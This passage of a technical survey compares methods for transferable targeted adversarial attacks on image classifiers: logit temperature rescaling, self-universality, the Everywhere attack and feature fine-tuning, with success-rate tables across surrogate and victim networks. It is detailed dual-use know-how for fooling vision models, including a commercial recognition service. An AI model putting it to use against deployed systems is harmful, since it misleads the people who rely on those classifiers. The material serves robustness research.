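The logit loss avoids the faults of cross-entropy by leaving out the softmax. Weng and colleagues kept the softmax but shrank the logits first. They tried rescaling by a constant, by the gap between the two highest logits, and by the lengths of the vectors that produce each logit. In attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, dividing every logit by 5 raised the success rate after 300 steps from 42.7% to 77.8%. The logit loss reached 71.8% in the same test.

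### Dividing by a constant

The simplest version divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

z̃ᵢ = zᵢ / T

The idea comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the softened probabilities of a larger one. Dividing the logits by T = 5 reduces a margin of 10 to 2 before the softmax, so with only two classes the target's probability is 0.88 instead of 0.99995. Weng and colleagues reasoned that if cross-entropy stalls at some margin v, this rescaling should let the margin grow to 5v.

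This reasoning is about the size of the gradient, which the sign step discards. But the temperature also changes the gradient's direction. Separating the two as before gives

∂J/∂φ = −((1 − p̃ₜ) / T) · [ Wₜ − Σᵢ≠ₜ q̃ᵢWᵢ ],  where q̃ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(zⱼ/T)

The factor in front of the bracket affects only the size of the gradient. Inside the bracket, T determines how widely the attack spreads its push against the rival classes. The last column of the table compares a rival with the strongest one, whose logit is 10 points higher.

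| T | A margin of 10 becomes | Target probability, two classes | Relative weight of the weaker rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 90% |

Ordinary cross-entropy (T = 1) gives almost no weight to the weaker rival. At T = 5 the attack pushes down the logits of a broader group of classes, and at T = 100 it pushes down nearly all of them equally.

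A higher temperature also delays rounding error. With two classes, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the target's probability to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17 when T = 1, but only at about 85 when T = 5.

### Dividing by the gap between the top two

A constant that suits one surrogate may not suit another. Weng and colleagues therefore also tried a divisor that adjusts itself at every step, the gap between the highest logit z₍₁₎ and the next highest z₍₂₎:

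z̃ᵢ = zᵢ / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎)

Once the target class has the highest logit, its rescaled logit is exactly 1 above the second highest. With only those two classes, its probability would be 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.731. Every other class adds a positive term to the denominator, so with more classes the probability is lower. If all 999 other classes tied for second place, it would be about 0.003.

Suppose the toy classifier's logits are 16 for ship (the target), 5 for dog and 3 for cat. The ordinary softmax gives "ship" a probability of 0.99998. Dividing the logits by 11, the gap between ship and dog, turns them into 1.45, 0.45 and 0.27, and the probability drops to 0.60. This is the same as using a softmax temperature of 11, and the temperature rises as the gap grows.

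For the rescaling to work, the attacker presumably treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, raising the target's logit would increase the divisor and bring the other rivals' rescaled logits closer to the target's, so lowering the target's logit would reduce the loss.

The rescaled margin of 1 is close to 1.28, the value Yu and colleagues derived as best for limiting rounding error with two classes. If rounding were the main remaining obstacle, this rescaling should clearly outperform a constant temperature. It does not when the source model is ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, which is further evidence that rounding plays a small part.

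### Using the angle to the target's weights

The third version rescales by length. Dividing a class's logit by the lengths of the feature vector φ and the weights Wᵢ, and dropping the constant, leaves the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Weng and colleagues maximise this cosine for the target class directly, without a softmax:

L = −(Wₜ·φ) / (‖Wₜ‖ ‖φ‖)

For a feature vector (3, 4) and target weights (1, 0), the target's logit is 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Doubling the features to (6, 8) doubles the logit but leaves the cosine at 0.6. Unlike the logit loss, the angle loss therefore improves only when the features point more nearly towards the target.

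Its gradient shows what else changes:

∂L/∂φ = −(1/‖φ‖) · [ Wₜ/‖Wₜ‖ − cos θ · φ/‖φ‖ ]

It does not include the weights of any other class. But the attack subtracts part of the current feature vector, including any features that still support other classes, so it may suppress those classes indirectly.

### Why the logit loss is a limiting case

Weng and colleagues also showed that the logit loss is what cross-entropy becomes at a very high temperature. As T grows, every zᵢ/T approaches zero and every exponential approaches 1. The softmax then gives each of the N classes a probability of about 1/N. Putting this into the gradient gives

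∂J/∂φ = −(1/T) Σᵢ p̃ᵢ(Wₜ − Wᵢ) ≈ −(1/T) · [ Wₜ − (1/N) Σᵢ Wᵢ ]

If the class weights sum to roughly zero, only −Wₜ/T remains. The gradient of the logit loss is −Wₜ, so the two gradients differ only by the factor T, which disappears when the attack takes the sign of the gradient.

Weng and colleagues state that the sum of the weights is very small, and the way classifiers are trained gives good reason to expect this. For each training image, cross-entropy changes the weights of all the classes by amounts that add up to zero, so ordinary gradient descent leaves their sum unchanged. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, then shrinks that sum towards zero.

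If the weights sum to zero, the average of all 1,000 logits is the same for every image. Raising the target's logit therefore widens its lead over the average by the same amount, so the logit loss also maximises a margin.

The experiments agree with the derivation. These are success rates after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 |
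|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| T = 1 | 42.7% | 29.1% | 18.4% |
| T = 2 | 67.7% | 53.9% | 36.1% |
| T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 47.5% |
| T = 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| T = 20 | 74.3% | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| T = 50 | 72.7% | 62.9% | 44.8% |
| T = 100 | 72.3% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% |

At T = 50 and T = 100, every figure is within 1.3 points of the logit loss. The results are also close earlier in the run. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, T = 100 reaches 30.0% after 20 steps and 64.7% after 100, compared with 31.4% and 64.0% for the logit loss. The plotted logits also follow similar curves.

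Choosing T from a short run would again have given the wrong setting. On the ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 pair, T = 2 is best at 20 steps, with 34.2% against 33.3% for T = 5 and 31.6% for T = 10. By step 300, it is more than 9 points below both.

### Results on different surrogates

The rescaled losses clearly outperform the logit loss on two of the four surrogates. The last column shows the average over all twelve surrogate–victim pairs after 300 steps.

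| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 22.9% |
| T = 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% | 2.7% | 23.7% |
| Top-two gap | 76.5% | 47.2% | 14.5% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
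| Angle | 77.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 21.6% |
| T = 5 with angle | 82.4% | 61.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 25.7% |

Rescaling the logits repairs cross-entropy, more than doubling its average success. However, a single rescaling beats the logit loss by less than 2 points on average, because it does better from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 but worse elsewhere.

VGG-16 is the main exception. When it is the surrogate, T = 5 reaches about half the success of the logit loss, and the angle loss fails almost completely. Higher temperatures do better, with success rates on DenseNet-121 of 13.8% at T = 20 and 14.5% at T = 50. Weng and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 needs a larger T because it has fewer convolutional layers, but one network is too little evidence for that. They do not explain why the angle loss fails.

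Combining T = 5 with the angle loss gives the best results when ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 is the source model. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it beats the logit loss by more than 18 points. Combining a constant temperature with scaling by the top-two gap does not improve results, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two gradients. This fits the formulas, since both types of scaling spread the gradient over more competing classes, while the angle loss stops longer feature vectors from lowering the loss.

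Weng and colleagues recommend the top-two gap as the safest choice across networks, and T = 5 with the angle loss for deeper ones. The first recommendation depends on the usual test targets, because the top-two gap does much worse when the target class ranks low for the original image. The top-two gap also scored lowest in a small test on Google's image-recognition service, with images built on all four surrogates. The service returned the target label for 12 of 100 images, compared with 15 for T = 5 and 16 for the logit loss. Differences of a few images are weak evidence, but there is no sign in these results that rescaling helps on this service.

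The best loss can also depend on the rest of the attack. Weng and colleagues replaced ordinary diverse inputs with a stronger version that renders the image onto a random 3D object before each gradient computation, and averaged the success rates over nine victim models.

| Surrogate | Logit | T = 5 | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.4% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| VGG-16 | 37.7% | 41.9% | 41.7% |
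| DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 16.9% | 17.7% | 16.3% |

With these transformations, cross-entropy with T = 5 beats the logit loss by 4 points when VGG-16 is the surrogate, so its earlier failure can't be due to the network alone. More varied views may make the surrogate's ranking of rival classes depend less on any one view of the image, and so better predict which classes other networks will confuse with the target.

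### Rescaling when training a generator

The same change helps generators. Weng and colleagues trained them for ten target classes against ResNet-50 and tested them on almost 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared cross-entropy at T = 5 with ordinary cross-entropy and with TTP's loss.

| Training loss | Average including ResNet-50 | Average over four victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 80.20% | 75.97% |
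| TTP | 83.12% | 79.65% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 91.98% | 90.18% |

The averages usually quoted are 91.98% for T = 5 and 83.12% for TTP, but they include the surrogate, which all three generators fool at least 97% of the time. Excluding the surrogate increases the lead over TTP from about 9 points to more than 10. T = 5 also leads when the generators are trained on paintings instead of photographs, averaging 87.4% on the four victims compared with 77.5% for TTP.

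Vanishing gradients are a more convincing explanation for a generator than for the iterative attack. Training a generator adds up the gradients from many images. Under ordinary cross-entropy, an image that already fools the surrogate with near certainty contributes almost nothing to that sum, so training does little to strengthen its attack. With T = 5, such an image keeps contributing for longer. The change in the gradient's direction probably helps too, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

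### Does suppressing rival classes help or hurt?

The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) margin loss performed poorly, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that lowering the other classes' logits is unnecessary and may hinder the attack. Weng and colleagues argue that a targeted attack should keep increasing the gap between the target's logit and those of other classes. Their temperature experiment suggests that both groups are partly right.

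As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the strongest rival, and the gradient points the same way as that of the uncapped C&W loss. As T becomes very large, the push against rivals spreads evenly and the attack becomes the logit loss. Transfer is worst at low temperatures, good at very high ones and best in between. Concentrating on the strongest rival therefore hurts transfer, while pushing against a group of leading rivals works slightly better than treating all classes equally. Rounding may exaggerate the failure at T = 0.5, where rounding begins at a margin of only about 9.

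Most of the benefit of rescaling comes from the loss no longer concentrating on the nearest rival class. When attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, raising the temperature T from 1 to 100 adds 29.6 points, and lowering it from 100 to 5 adds another 5.5. Zhao and colleagues' explanation accounts for the first gain, but it can't explain why an intermediate temperature beats the logit loss.

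Weng and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete, because T = 5 transfers better than the logit loss from ResNet-50 even though it produces smaller logits. The angle loss transfers about as well as T = 5 from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, although it doesn't explicitly compare the target with any other class. The features that raise the target's lead over other classes probably matter more than the size of that lead.

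Evidence from other tasks is inconclusive. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) attacked networks that detect whether someone has resized or filtered an image. The attacks ran until they reached a chosen confidence. Raising that confidence generally improved transfer, although it helped little for some pairs of networks where the gradient had almost vanished. But higher confidence required more visible distortion, so the improvement may have come partly from larger perturbations.

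Zeng and colleagues offer the best account of when suppression should work. They compared the classes that ResNet-50 ranked 2nd to 500th for an image with those it ranked lower, leaving out the true class. Three victim networks also gave the higher-ranked classes more confidence, both before and after the attack. Rivals on the surrogate are therefore likely to be rivals on other networks, which is a reason to suppress them. But comparing two halves of the classes is a coarse test, and it does not show that different networks agree on the few closest rivals.

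But the closest rivals often resemble the target, so lowering their logits may lower the target's as well. Zeng and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by removing the part of the suppression that works against the main objective. For the first three quarters of the run, their attack raises the target's logit and lowers the true class's. It then picks the ten other classes with the highest confidence, adds up their logits and computes the gradient g_r of that sum. If g is the main gradient, the attack uses only the part of g_r at right angles to it:

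g⊥ = g_r − ((g_r · g) / ‖g‖²) · g

In the earlier tabby-cat example, brightening one pixel raises the tabby logit by 2 and the tiger-cat logit by 3. Suppose that brightening a second pixel raises the tiger-cat logit by 1 and leaves the tabby logit unchanged. An attack on the full difference between the two logits darkens both pixels, which lowers the tabby logit by 2. The part of the tiger-cat gradient at right angles to the tabby gradient involves only the second pixel. An attack that raises the tabby logit and uses only this part of the tiger-cat gradient brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Both logits then rise by 2, whereas brightening the first pixel alone would raise the tiger-cat logit by 3.

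After 200 steps, this method reached 74.9% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 48.1% in the other direction, against 70.0% and 42.6% for the logit loss. From VGG-16, where T = 5 did badly, it scored 11.2% on ResNet-50 and 13.6% on DenseNet-121, while the logit loss scored 10.2% and 13.6%. Some of the gain may come from lowering the true class's logit, but the results show that an attack can suppress rival classes while keeping the strengths of the logit loss.

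### Later versions of the objective

*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* proposes a more general approach, the Adversarial Optimisation Scheme. Inspired by adversarial learning, the scheme transforms the logits before they enter either cross-entropy or the Poincaré and triplet loss. The paper's separate Balanced Logit Loss uses the true class's logit as well as the target's. Like Zeng and colleagues' method, this loss supports suppressing at least the true class.

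*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* tries to remove the need to choose a temperature for each surrogate. One version divides the logits by their standard deviation σ times a constant. This beats the logit loss but trails a fixed temperature, and the paper's explanation is that σ keeps growing during the attack and makes the softmax too flat. The preferred version uses the divisor

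C = (z₍₁₎ − μ) / (σ · T)

where μ is the mean of the logits and T is 2. Once the target has the highest logit, C is half its lead over the average class, measured in standard deviations. A larger T makes this divisor smaller, the opposite of its role in ordinary temperature scaling.

With T = 2, the divisor C cannot exceed 15.8, because none of 1,000 numbers can lie more than √999, or about 31.6, standard deviations above their mean. C therefore acts as a temperature that can change during the attack but never gets high enough to turn cross-entropy into the logit loss. Setting T to 1 doubles the limit and brings the attack closer to the logit loss. In a test that used ResNet-50 as the source model and also mixed in features from clean images, average success on ten networks was 80.6% with T = 2, 76.9% with T = 1 and 75.4% with the logit loss.

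However, the formula does not correct for networks whose logits are larger overall, because doubling every logit doubles both the lead and the standard deviation, which leaves C unchanged.

The paper compared the losses using a version of diverse inputs that shrinks the image back to its original size after padding. The table shows the average success on sixteen networks, including the surrogate.

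| Surrogate | Logit | T = 5 | T = 10 | Top-two gap | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 55.7% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

The normalised version beats the logit loss on all four surrogates, but its lead over the best earlier rescaling is at most 1.8 points. In another comparison in the same paper, also with these inputs, it reaches 25.3% from DenseNet-121, below the 25.7% for T = 10. The normalised version also does slightly worse than the logit loss when the attack averages gradients over darkened copies of the image. VGG-16, the surrogate that most needed a different temperature, was not among the four.

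The independent 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues found no advantage for rescaling. It lists the three versions from Weng and colleagues as one attack, which averaged 11.0% success when transferred from ResNet-50 to twelve victims, five of them defended. The logit loss averaged 11.2%. Both attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself on only about 57% of images, whereas the logit loss had reached at least 98% on the surrogate in the 2024 comparison. The difference may come from the weights, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. If they attacked those weights, a temperature tuned on the older ones may no longer have been suitable.

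## What stops a long attack from overfitting its surrogate?

A perturbation that still produces its target class when added to other photographs tends to transfer better to other networks. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) built an attack on this observation in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*. Attackers rarely have many networks to optimise on, so Wei and colleagues turned to universal perturbations as a substitute. A universal perturbation can push almost any image into the target class only if the features it adds outweigh those of the image. Networks trained on the same data probably learn similar features for each class, so a perturbation that does this on one network has a good chance of working on another.

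To check the link between universality and targeted transfer, Wei and colleagues attacked the 1,000 test images on DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy, once with plain sign steps and once with the standard baseline. They added each perturbation to all the other images and counted how many DenseNet-121 assigned to the target class. For every image, the count was higher with the baseline's perturbation. The baseline's perturbations also made the middle-layer features of different images more alike. Since the baseline transfers better than plain sign steps, they concluded that universality and targeted transfer go together.

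This evidence is thin because it compares two attacks on one surrogate, and the attacks differ by all three standard additions, any of which could improve both universality and transfer. A stronger test would be to check whether, among the 1,000 perturbations from a single attack, the more universal ones transfer more often. The link also fails across surrogates, since VGG-16 produced by far the most successful universal perturbations in Zhao and colleagues' experiment but is a poor surrogate.

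Liu, Peng and colleagues took attacked images from 12 attacks under 40 settings, rotated, rescaled or otherwise transformed them, and measured how well the surrogate, ResNet-50, still classified them as the target class. Robustness to most geometric transformations correlated strongly with transfer to 14 victim models, even across different attacks. Robustness to colour changes was informative about transfer only when comparing settings of the same attack. An attacker can measure this robustness without access to the victim, and Liu, Peng and colleagues used it to tune their own attack on 50 images.

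They also measured how much an attack without random transformations makes the surrogate's features diverge from those of other networks. For each of 1,000 images, they found the 100 images with the most similar features in each network, then computed the share of these neighbours that two networks had in common. Random neighbours would overlap by about 10%. The surrogate, ResNet-50, shared 42% of its neighbours with the victims on clean images but only 12% on attacked images, barely more than chance. The attack had rearranged the surrogate's features almost completely, and the victims' features had not changed in the same way.

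### The self-universality attack

Making a perturbation work on many photographs normally requires many photographs. Wei and colleagues used different parts of the same photograph instead. Each step of their attack works as follows:

1. Crop a random region covering 10% of the clean image's area, about 95 × 95 pixels, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Add the current perturbation, uncropped, to both the whole image and the enlarged crop.
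3. Apply diverse inputs to both and pass them through the surrogate.
4. Compute the target loss for each, and the cosine similarity between their features at a middle layer.
5. Take the gradient with respect to the perturbation and update it as in the standard baseline.

Write L(x) for the enlarged crop, δ for the perturbation and φₗ for the features at layer l. The attack then minimises

J(x + δ, t) + J(L(x) + δ, t) − λ · cos( φₗ(x + δ), φₗ(L(x) + δ) )

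The crop might show only grass, or part of a dog's ear. The same perturbation has to produce the target class on both the crop and the whole picture, so it can't depend on how it combines with one background. The similarity term favours perturbations that give the two inputs similar features in the surrogate's middle layers. Wei and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.001. They took the features from the third of four layers they tried, because shallow layers respond mostly to edges and the deepest is too closely tied to the surrogate's classification task.

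With cross-entropy, the standard baseline averaged 9.8% over the twelve surrogate–victim pairs. Adding the cropped input raised this to 10.9%, and adding the similarity term as well raised it to 15.6%. The similarity term therefore accounts for most of the improvement. (The paper's main results for the full attack average 17.4%, so the ablation may have used slightly different settings.)

Small crops worked better than large ones, although Wei and colleagues did not test any below 10% of the image. The position of the crop mattered less. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the success rates were 33.0% for crops from the centre, 33.6% for crops from the corners and 39.4% for crops from anywhere. This suggests that the attack benefits from variety and doesn't need the original object in view. Replacing the crops with random noise reduced success to 3.1%, below the 18.4% baseline without crops,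 so variety alone is not enough. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of converging on noise.

### Slow to start, and less useful with the logit loss

The self-universality attack does badly in a short run. These are the success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Attack | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.1% | 39.7% | 44.3% |
| Cross-entropy with self-universality | 6.2% | 27.8% | 54.2% |
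| Logit loss | 30.4% | 64.4% | 71.8% |
| Logit loss with self-universality | 23.8% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Self-universality requires a perturbation that works on both the whole image and a crop that keeps changing, and such a perturbation takes longer to find. Adding self-universality to a cross-entropy attack cuts the success rate by more than three quarters at 20 steps but raises it by 10 percentage points at 300 steps. The attack has probably not converged by then, because its success rate nearly doubled over the last 200 steps.

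With the logit loss, the gain at 300 steps is only 3.7 points. Wei and colleagues explain that the logit loss can grow without limit while cosine similarity is bounded, which makes similarity harder to maximise. In terms of gradients, the similarity term, like any added term, gains influence as cross-entropy saturates, even with a weight of 0.001, but it probably stays weak throughout alongside the logit loss. Wei and colleagues tuned λ with cross-entropy and used the same value for both losses, so a larger λ might have helped the logit loss more.

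Some of the improvement with cross-entropy in the ablation may therefore come from adding a term that does not saturate, whether or not that term makes the perturbation more universal. The gain with the logit loss is smaller but is better evidence for self-universality. Averaged over the twelve pairs, self-universality raises the success rate with the logit loss from 22.6% to 25.6%. It also helps when the attacker already renders the image onto random 3D objects. With the logit loss and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success in that test rose from 81.0% to 91.7% on VGG-16 and from 66.9% to 72.0% on Inception-v3.

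Self-universality takes more computation than the baseline for the same number of steps, because each step passes two images through the surrogate. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that it increased the time per image from 1.23 to 2.21 seconds, using the logit loss, 300 steps and a version of diverse inputs that restores the image to its original size. The baseline could have run for about 540 steps in that time. With cross-entropy, the extra steps would probably not close a 10-point gap, since going from 100 to 300 steps added less than 5 points. With the logit loss, they might recover a good part of the 3.7 points.

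The same test shows that disturbing the surrogate can work better than adding a crop. Clean feature mixup, an earlier method that Liang and colleagues reran, blends features from other, unattacked images into randomly chosen inner layers at each step:

z′ = (1 − α) · z + α · z_clean

Here z is the attacked image's features and α is a random mixing ratio for each channel. The mixing means the perturbation has to produce the target class despite competing features inside the network. The average success rate over nine victim models, excluding the surrogate, was 44.0% for the baseline, 48.5% with self-universality and 72.0% with clean feature mixup. Clean feature mixup took only 1.39 seconds per image.

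Disturbing the surrogate helps only while it remains a working classifier, because otherwise its gradients are not useful. Liang and colleagues added learned disturbances to the mixup and varied how many of the eligible layers they disturbed at each step. When they disturbed all of them, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack's success fell to nearly zero.

### Attacking every region of the image

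An attack can also overfit by putting all the evidence for the target in one place. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows an example, an image attacked on VGG-16 with "marmoset" as the target. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a class's score. For "marmoset", it highlighted the lower part of a crown of flowers on VGG-16, but the lower right of the image on ResNet-50. The attack failed on all three victims. According to the paper, the regions that matter for the true class are usually similar across networks, while those for the target differ much more.

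The attacker can't know which regions the victim model relies on, so the Everywhere attack tries to put the target in every region. At each step, it divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and picks nine of the sixteen blocks at random. For each block, it makes an input showing only that block, in its original place, with the average colour of the dataset everywhere else. It then computes the target loss on these nine inputs together with the whole image.

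The Everywhere attack sets a stricter requirement than self-universality, because the piece of perturbation inside one block has to produce the target alone. In Wei and colleagues' self-universality attack, the complete perturbation covers each enlarged crop, so distant parts of it can still work together. The extended version of *Everywhere Attack* (2025) argues that making each block work alone avoids complicated interactions between distant regions, which earlier research had linked to poor transfer.

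After 200 steps, the success rates without and with the method were as follows:

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.9% → 62.3% | 70.0% → 78.5% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 11.3% → 50.6% | 36.3% → 54.2% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.3% → 16.4% | 10.6% → 21.8% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 2.5% → 9.6% | 3.6% → 14.3% |

The improvement with VGG-16 as the surrogate is notable because longer runs did not help cross-entropy on that model, and some of the rescaled losses performed poorly.

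Zeng, Cui and colleagues also measured how much of the victim's highlighted region the surrogate's region covers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, average coverage rose from 38% to 65% on ResNet-50 and from 25% to 50% on Inception-v3. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because an attack that spreads the target over the image enlarges the surrogate's highlighted region, which then covers more of any other region. Better transfer could also change which parts of the image matter to the victim.

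Universal perturbations provide a more direct test. When Zeng, Cui and colleagues repeated Zhao and colleagues' grey-picture test for 100 target classes, the Everywhere method raised cross-entropy's success from 8.0% to 28.3% on DenseNet-121 and from 19.2% to 61.5% on VGG-16. Making a pattern work in separate regions of one image therefore also made it work on other images, as expected from Wei and colleagues' idea. With "chickadee" as the target, the ordinary logit attack produced a pattern with one large bird, whereas the Everywhere version produced at least four small ones.

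The method needs far more computation than self-universality, because it passes ten images through the surrogate at each step. Some of the improvement may come from averaging ten gradients, whatever the inputs are. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested seven other image transformations and found that averaging over ten transformed copies at each step, instead of using one, raised success on convolutional victims by 3.5 to 13.3 points. That could explain much of the 8.5-point gain in transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with the logit loss, but is unlikely to explain the 39-point gain in transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 with cross-entropy. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also ranks the Everywhere attack far above self-universality.

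### Fine-tuning the finished image

Feature-space fine-tuning leaves the main attack as it is and adds a short second stage. The attacker first runs an ordinary attack for 160 steps, then works out which features at a middle layer of the surrogate matter most for the target. To do this, the attacker hides random parts of the attacked image, computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the features, and averages this gradient over many such masked copies. The averaging removes some of what is peculiar to the surrogate. The same procedure on the clean image, using the true class's logit, shows which features support the true class. The two sets of weights combine into

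Δ = Δₜ − 0.2 · Δ_y

For the last ten steps, the attacker keeps Δ fixed and changes the image to increase the weighted sum of its features, Σ Δ · φₗ(x′). This strengthens features that support the target and weakens those that support the true class.

Suppose the layer has only two features, with target weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and true-class weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The combined weights are 0.5 and −0.1, so fine-tuning raises the first feature and slightly lowers the second, even though both support the target.

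*Two Heads Are Better Than One* extends this stage by averaging the successive images instead of keeping only the last. The rationale is that the fine-tuned image tends to circle the edge of a region where the loss is low and flat, and that the centre should transfer better. Each image has 0.8 times the weight of the next, so the last of ten makes up about 22% of the average. Averaging can't break the perturbation limit, because an average of permitted values always lies within the permitted range.

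| Surrogate → victim | Loss in the main run | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | cross-entropy | 44.9% | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | logit | 70.0% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 11.3% | 34.8% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | logit | 37.1% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | cross-entropy | 0.3% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
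| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | logit | 10.2% | 15.5% | 16.9% |

The attacks without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps, which takes about as long as 160 steps plus ten of fine-tuning, so more computation can't explain these gains. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, ten steps of fine-tuning with averaging more than quadruple the success rate of cross-entropy and bring it within 3 points of the fine-tuned logit attack. The averaged version also smooths the feature weights and hides whole patches instead of single pixels, so averaging may not account for all of the difference between the last two columns.

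Fine-tuning also takes smaller steps, of 1 instead of 2 at the usual perturbation limit, according to Zeng, Chen and Peng in *TA feature FT*, the notes to their code for the original method. Ten steps can then change a pixel value by at most 10, which probably preserves much of the main attack's perturbation. They also warn against comparing a fine-tuned attack with a different baseline, since the main attack largely determines the result. Cross-entropy with the original fine-tuning still does worse than the plain logit loss when ResNet-50 is the surrogate.

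The last ten steps of cross-entropy with fine-tuning move the objective to a middle layer. They also replace the saturating cross-entropy loss, because the feature weights come from the target's logit. Running 160 steps of cross-entropy followed by ten of the plain logit loss would show how much the change of loss contributes, but neither paper reports that comparison.

### Is the loss still the bottleneck?

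Methods that keep cross-entropy for most or all of the run can achieve higher success than the plain logit loss, which suggests that the loss is not the only obstacle. The next table shows average success over the usual twelve surrogate–victim pairs.

| Added method | Cross-entropy without | Cross-entropy with | Logit without | Logit with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-universality, 300 steps | 9.8% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 25.6% |
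| Everywhere, 200 steps | 9.9% | 24.0% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuning with averaging | 9.8% | 24.6% | 21.7% | 30.4% |

Cross-entropy combined with either the Everywhere attack or fine-tuning outperforms the logit loss alone. When both losses are combined with the same method, the logit loss's lead over cross-entropy shrinks by roughly a third with self-universality or the Everywhere attack, and by half with fine-tuning. But the logit loss stays ahead in all three cases, so choosing a better loss is still worthwhile.

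The two problems also overlap, because how quickly cross-entropy saturates depends on the input the surrogate classifies. A surrogate may give the target a probability near 1 on the whole image but a low probability when only one block is visible. The factor 1 − pₜ is then large for that block, so the block dominates the combined gradient until it too is classified as the target. In the Everywhere attack, cross-entropy thus shifts the optimisation towards the regions where the perturbation is weakest. This may be why cross-entropy gains more from the method than the logit loss does, though nobody seems to have tested it.

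Even a loss that does not saturate needs random transformations. Liu, Peng and colleagues measured their effect by running every attack for 900 steps from ResNet-50 with one of Weng and colleagues' rescaled losses. With only momentum and gradient smoothing, the average success rate on 14 victims was 0.8%. Ordinary diverse inputs raised it to 22.4%. Their own method, which rescales blocks of the image separately and changes colours, reached 83.0%. It took 1.45 seconds per image, almost the same as diverse inputs, so the improvement came from more useful variety at each step.

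*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement* (2024) finds that overfitting to a surrogate that generalises poorly can hurt targeted transfer, and retrains the surrogate to generalise better before attacking it. Light adversarial training of the surrogate can also help. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, replacing ResNet-50 with a slightly adversarially trained version raised cross-entropy's success on Inception-v3 from 3.9% to 14.4%, compared with 9.1% for the logit loss on the ordinary ResNet-50. On VGG-16, however, the same change lowered cross-entropy's success from 30.5% to 24.8%.

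## How large is the gap that remains?

The highest success rates for targeted transfer mostly come from one pair of networks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. In Qin and colleagues' longer runs, the standard baseline's targeted success rate on this pair was 26 percentage points below its untargeted rate after 300 steps. With Inception-v3 as the victim, the gap was 75 points. The target class and the victim's defences can change the gap just as much.

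### Inception-v3 as victim and surrogate

Inception-v3 was hard to attack and a poor surrogate in the 2021 tests. Attacks using the logit loss succeeded at most 9.4% of the time against it, and at most 5.3% of the time when it was the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggested that its heavily engineered design, which includes two auxiliary classifiers (extra outputs attached to inner layers), might explain its resistance to attack.

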